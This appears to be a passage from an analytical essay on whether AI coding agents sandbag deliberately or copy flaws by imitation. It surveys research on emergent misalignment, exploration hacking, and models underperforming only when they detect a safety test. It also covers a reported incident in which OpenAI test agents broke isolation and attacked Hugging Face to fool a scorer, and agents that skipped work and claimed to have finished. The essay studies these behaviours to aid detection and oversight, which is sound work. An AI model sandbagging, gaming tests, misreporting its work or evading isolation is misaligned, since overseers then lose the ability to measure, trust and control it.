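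But the character isn't always consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model on six kinds of bad data, including insecure code. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. Harmful models describing themselves as aligned could mean that no single character explains the behaviour, though a deceptive character would also call itself aligned.

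Some evidence also suggests that the change goes deeper than ordinary role-play. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes to measure how true a model internally represents a statement to be, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, the scores of false claims that those figures would have believed rose by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version of the model, the scores of false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. However, the two sets of claims were different, and more thorough character training produced a shift of 0.12, so the difference may be one of degree. Even a large change in what a model represents as true is not the same as a goal.

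Most tests of emergent misalignment don't check whether a model has a goal by changing which actions would bring about an outcome and seeing whether the model's behavior changes too. Some of the answers suggest that the model has no such goal, since a model that wanted AIs to rule over humans would do better not to tell a stranger.

Golechha and colleagues have a small result that suggests more strategic behaviour. They added various sentences to the prompt of a model that had learned to cheat. Telling it that it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically did. It also behaved well every time it mentioned a test in its reasoning. A model hiding its behaviour would act this way, but they tested only two models and weren't confident in the effect. The word "evaluation" might also just lead the model to imitate text in which an AI behaves well.

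The closest example in code is an older proof of concept, *Inducing Unprompted Misalignment in LLMs* (2024). A researcher fine-tuned GPT-4 on 10 to 20 coding examples, up to half of which contained deliberate vulnerabilities. The examples included a statement that the model had noticed a reason to write good or bad code, but they didn't include the reason. The researcher then told the model which company owned it and which company it was helping. The model inserted vulnerabilities more often when it was helping a competitor of its owner.

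Here the quality of the code depended on who would benefit, even without an instruction to harm competitors. But the training examples had described vulnerabilities as "consistent with my goals", so the model only had to supply the goals. Those it gave ranged from taking over the world to avoiding a "Kolmogorov complexity bomb", a meaningless phrase. This looks more like inventing a motive to suit the story than pursuing a stable goal.

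### When the character is a schemer

A character in a story can have goals even if the model that writes the story has none. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a line of private reasoning about a goal it must not reveal. Claude wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, and planned how to hide it. Its training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so Claude was probably completing a familiar kind of story.

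Suppose a model plays an AI that fears new restrictions, and it fails a coding test. If it fails because such stories usually include a failed test, it will fail whether or not failing helps the character. That isn't strategic underperformance, and it isn't strictly imitative underperformance either, because the model is matching a plot rather than the quality of code it has been shown. But if the model fails only when a low score would protect the character, and does well when a high score would, its performance depends on what the score would do for the character. I would call that strategic underperformance, even though the model learned to do this by imitation.

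It would still be unclear where the goal came from. Marks and colleagues describe two opposite views. In one, the language model is like an operating system that runs the assistant as a simulated person, and only that person has goals. In the other, the model has its own agency and uses the assistant as a mask. Researchers could look for evidence by using prompts that give the model different roles. If it stops underperforming in a new role, the goal probably belonged to the original character. If it protects the same outcome in every role, and also when it completes a plain code file, a goal outside the character becomes more plausible.

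This difference affects how to recover the lost performance. If the goal belongs to a character, prompting the model to play a different role might be enough, much as a prompt describing a helpful assistant restored the coding ability of Tarun, the model trained to write worse code. A new role would be less likely to work on a model that pursues the same goal in every role.

None of these studies shows that an emergently misaligned model plans to underperform. The models fine-tuned on insecure code write vulnerabilities because their training rewarded that, and nobody seems to have tested whether they also deliberately do worse on coding tests when a good score would lead to restrictions. Researchers could test this with Betley and colleagues' models trained on secure code, undisclosed insecure code and requested insecure code. Each model would get the same programming problems twice, once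 where a high score leads to restrictions and once where a low score does. If only the model trained on undisclosed insecure code did worse, and only when a high score led to restrictions, that would be good evidence that its training had led to strategic underperformance. If it did equally badly in both cases, a loss of ability or a trained habit would be the simpler explanation.

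## Which kind of underperformance might future systems show?

On the Codex curve, the gap between what a model can write and what it does write grew with model size. Developers keep building larger models, so it is reasonable to expect the gap to widen for as long as the trend lasts. The trend doesn't support the further claim that future models will hold back deliberately, by writing bad code on purpose.

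More parameters and more data make a model better at predicting how a file continues. In the worked example with careful and careless authors, a model with perfect bug detection had a 43-point gap without having a goal, and better prediction would not have given it one. To sandbag, a model needs a goal that a poor result serves, and the argument from scale leaves out where that goal would come from.

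Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who is very worried about later systems, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that training on a purely predictive loss should produce "a predictor, not an agent", however far developers scale it. At the beginning of 2024, he estimated a 5–10% chance that scaling up pre-trained models would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment. He thinks his argument has held up through substantial scaling since then, and now estimates 1–5%.

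Scale could still provide other things that sandbagging requires. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) list what a model would need to resist training on purpose. It must recognise that it is in training, tend to reason strategically, find a strategy that works, act on it, and keep acting on it while training works against it. Larger models will probably get better at recognising their situation and finding strategies. That would make sandbagging more feasible for a model that already has a reason to do it, but wouldn't give a model that reason.

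### Why imitation might continue

A coding agent depends on existing code much more than Codex did. Codex's prompt contained three short functions above its task, whereas an agent searches a whole project for code to build on. As more programmers use agents, other models will have written more of that code.

Code from another model can be more misleading than an old human bug, because it often comes with a confident description. Redwood Research's April 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws mainly on its author's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These agents often cheated on very hard tasks, and later agents on the same project typically didn't flag the cheating. The author thinks this is partly because the earlier agent's write-up had convinced them. A flawed context can therefore contain both a faulty function and a statement that the function works.

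Whether copied flaws pile up depends on how closely agents copy. In the C and C++ projects that Sun and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9% of the time when the related code was secure and 58% of the time when it was insecure. Suppose, as a rough model, that every failure is a vulnerability and that each new piece of code becomes the only template for the next. If x is the chance that one piece is vulnerable, the chance for the next piece is

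x′ = 0.09 + 0.49x

This settles at about 18%, whether the project starts out fully secure or fully insecure. Under these assumptions, copying makes flaws about twice as common as they would be with only secure templates, but the code doesn't get steadily worse. With a security reminder in the prompt, the failure rates were 0% and 32%, and in the same calculation the flaws fall to zero. Real projects are messier, because a new function has many possible templates and people also repair old code.

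### Why it might fade

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to reward working code. Jang and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, which shows how this works against copied flaws. The model attempts one problem several times, and the algorithm compares the reward Rᵢ for each attempt with the rewards for the whole group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / sd(R)

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. Suppose a model succeeds 42% of the time after flawed code, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the insecure repositories. All eight attempts in a group would fail only about 1% of the time, so nearly every group would contain a success to reinforce. An imitative gap should therefore shrink if developers train on flawed contexts and the reward detects the flaw.

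Security flaws such as a missing length check are hard to detect because ordinary test suites rarely include the attacks that would expose them. Agents are therefore likely to stop copying functional bugs before they stop copying security flaws or poor design.

### What agents will do for a high score

Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, so it directly discourages underperformance of any kind, but it can cause other problems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, largely in an effort to pass their test.

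METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to message each other through a shared software repository, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

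Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. METR used AI agents to read the transcripts and produce these counts, which its staff did not have time to check carefully.

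Some agents accepted worse results for themselves, though in a way that is close to the opposite of sandbagging. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task but would produce information for the others. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

These sacrifices don't quite amount to strategic underperformance. The failure helped nobody and was only an unwanted side effect of the experiment. Some of the volunteers also thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a calculated flag. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment later cancelled its attempt because the benefit didn't seem worth the risk to its task.

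The agents had no reason to aim for a low score, but they still showed much of what sandbagging would require. They paid close attention to how OpenAI would score them, planned around it for days, and sometimes gave up their own chances in order to help other agents.

An agent has a strategic reason to underperform only if scoring well threatens something it values. A model that cares only about its current score has no such reason, but one that also cares about later scores, or about how other copies of itself do, might hold back if a good result would lead to restrictions. The July agents' concern for their peers makes this possibility less far-fetched. METR did not investigate how that concern arose in training, although one researcher mentioned that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

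### Can a model resist the training itself?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model tries. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that wanted to hide an ability could exploit this by avoiding good solutions throughout training. Researchers call this exploration hacking, which Jang and colleagues define as strategically altering exploration during training to influence the outcome.

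The strategy requires a model to fail very consistently. If it slips and solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, about a third of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. At a rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% will.

Jang and colleagues tested whether a model could keep underperforming. They made versions of Qwen3-14B that underperformed and then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the lost ability.

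| Task | How the researchers produced the underperformance | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | An instruction in the prompt | Full recovery within 100 steps |
| KernelBench | Training that rewarded poor results | Scores stayed low for over 500 steps |
| Multiple-choice biology questions | Training to choose a wrong answer | Accuracy rose from 25% to over 50% |
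| Multiple-choice biology questions | Training to choose the shortest answer | No recovery |
| BigCodeBench (Python functions) | 40 steps of training on deliberately buggy code | Scores rose to two or three times their starting level |
| BigCodeBench | 180 steps of the same training | Little recovery |

The biology results show why consistency matters. The model that chose the shortest answer resisted better than the model that chose a wrong answer, even though it followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared with 95%. Always choosing the shortest option gives the same answer, and so the same reward, on every attempt. A model that picks among several wrong answers varies more and sometimes chooses the right one.

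For BigCodeBench, the researchers instructed a much larger model to reason about whether a safety team was testing it and to write faulty code if so. They then trained Qwen on the results without those instructions. The cue for testing was a line that loads Inspect, a software framework that safety testers often use. The trained Qwen passed about 65% of the test cases when that line was absent and about 20% when it was present. Its faulty programs ran without errors but contained logical bugs.

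Jang and colleagues found resistance harder to achieve on coding tasks than on multiple-choice questions. A program can pass some of its tests and fail others, so even deliberately bad attempts earn different rewards, and training can build on the better ones. This is mildly reassuring for code, although the most heavily trained model still resisted. All the experiments used one family of models and one version of the algorithm, so a stronger method might have recovered more performance.

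The researchers induced these cases by supplying both the underperformance and the model's stated reasons for it. The cases show that a model can resist this kind of training, but they do not show that a model would develop a motive to resist on its own.

To study willingness, the researchers falsely told leading models that they were in training. When the prompt included a full explanation and a suggested strategy, accuracy on dangerous-knowledge questions fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When told only that they were in training, most models answered honestly or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons.

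In another version, 12 models found the information in files while answering virology questions. A language model judge classified 23.3% of attempts as exploration hacking when the files explained everything and 17.9% when they explained the least. With 240 attempts per condition, this difference is weak evidence that the extra explanation mattered.

Jang and colleagues conclude that current leading models don't do this spontaneously, and that many reason about their training without acting on it. The 17.9% figure, about one attempt in six, fits this conclusion poorly. But the files still described the training situation, and the judge had to distinguish a wish to avoid training from a reluctance to share dangerous knowledge, which is hard. The experiment is worth repeating on ordinary programming tasks, where models have no safety reason to answer badly.

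### What researchers expect

Unlike the size trend, the Codex paper's warning about models trained on user approval describes a possible source of harmful behaviour. When a task is too hard for graders to check, they may approve code that looks right but is wrong.

A Redwood Research post describes a milder form of this in current systems. On large, vaguely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 often skipped the difficult parts and then claimed to have finished. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. The post calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it to reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade.

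The admission suggests that the model had some access to the truth, but the author doesn't think it was sabotaging the work. The post attributes the behaviour to a mixture of learned habits and motivated reasoning, with no coherent goal behind it, and that seems the better reading. A model that skips a step and reports success is trying to get a good grade, and the poor result is a side effect. This also differs from imitation, because the model can cut corners even in a project with excellent code.

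The post's author was using agents on unusually difficult tasks, so ordinary programmers may see much less of this behaviour. The author gives about a 70% chance that it will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and about a 45% chance that it will virtually disappear, but thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist where even human experts disagree about what counts as good work.

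Fixing only the visible symptoms could make things worse. Training might keep rewarding models that game it, while developers select the training methods whose models behave best in everyday use. Redwood Research points out that this combination would favour models that game their training and behave well elsewhere. These could be schemers, which behave well for now to gain power later, but other kinds of model would also fit.

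Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned and worries mainly about reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as running a company. In early 2024 he gave this route a 20–25% chance of ending in catastrophe, his highest estimate for the three routes he considered. Such tasks reward gathering resources and influence, and he expects that enough training on them would produce agents with long-term goals. Most such agents would pretend to share their developers' aims in order to keep their own goals. Training based only on results could not then correct them.

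He gave another 10–15% to the risk that reinforcement learning selects a misaligned character that the model already knows how to play. He expects that, as models improve, training will favour characters based on how a real superintelligence might behave over those drawn from fiction about AI. Such a character, if misaligned, would be better at hiding. This risk depends on model size as well as on reinforcement learning.

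When Hubinger wrote this in 2025, he thought developers had done little training on long real-world tasks, so his main worry was largely untested. The most speculative part of his argument is the step from long-term goals to deception. Even if he is right, an agent that pretends to share its developers' aims would usually do its work well. It would underperform only where showing an ability might lead to restrictions, or where good work would help people detect or control it.

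Others expect harmful goals to be rare or correctable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models learn to understand human values from human text, and that developers can fail many times and learn from each mistake. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

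The argument about learning from mistakes works well when developers can see the mistakes. They can see unfinished work, and the July agents wrote many of their plans openly in their reasoning. The argument works less well for sandbagging, because a model that sandbags successfully just looks less capable. Transformer also quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that alignment work is still "on easy mode", since current models aren't really superhuman.

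The next few generations of coding agents are more likely to copy flaws and oversell their work than to fail deliberately. Training that developers already do can produce the first two behaviors, whereas deliberate failure also requires a goal that a high score would threaten.

### Signs of a change

Several observations would suggest that a model had begun to underperform strategically:

- Its code gets worse when a good result would lead to restrictions, although the repository is the same and nobody has told it to fail. This would be the clearest sign.
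- Its flaws don't resemble anything nearby and are concentrated in software that people use to monitor or restrict AI systems. A model that only imitates has no reason to do worse on such software than on an online shop with equally good code.
- Reinforcement learning fails to raise its score, but brief fine-tuning on correct examples does. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, about 100 steps of fine-tuning on a smaller model's solutions fully restored even the most resistant coding model.
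- Small random changes to its weights improve its code. In the same experiments, moderate changes partly restored the hidden coding ability while making the model worse at tasks where it wasn't holding back. An honest but incapable model should generally just get worse.
- It works out for itself that a high score would harm its interests, and then scores lower. Reasoning about this without acting on it is a weaker sign, and Jang and colleagues have already seen it. Developers can watch for the change only while models put such thoughts into readable text.

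If any of these signs appeared, investigators would next need to find out where the goal came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of future incidents to ask whether the behaviour emerged suddenly and whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced it. If deliberate failures began after a run in which low scores had helped the model avoid some later bad outcome, that run would be the most likely source.
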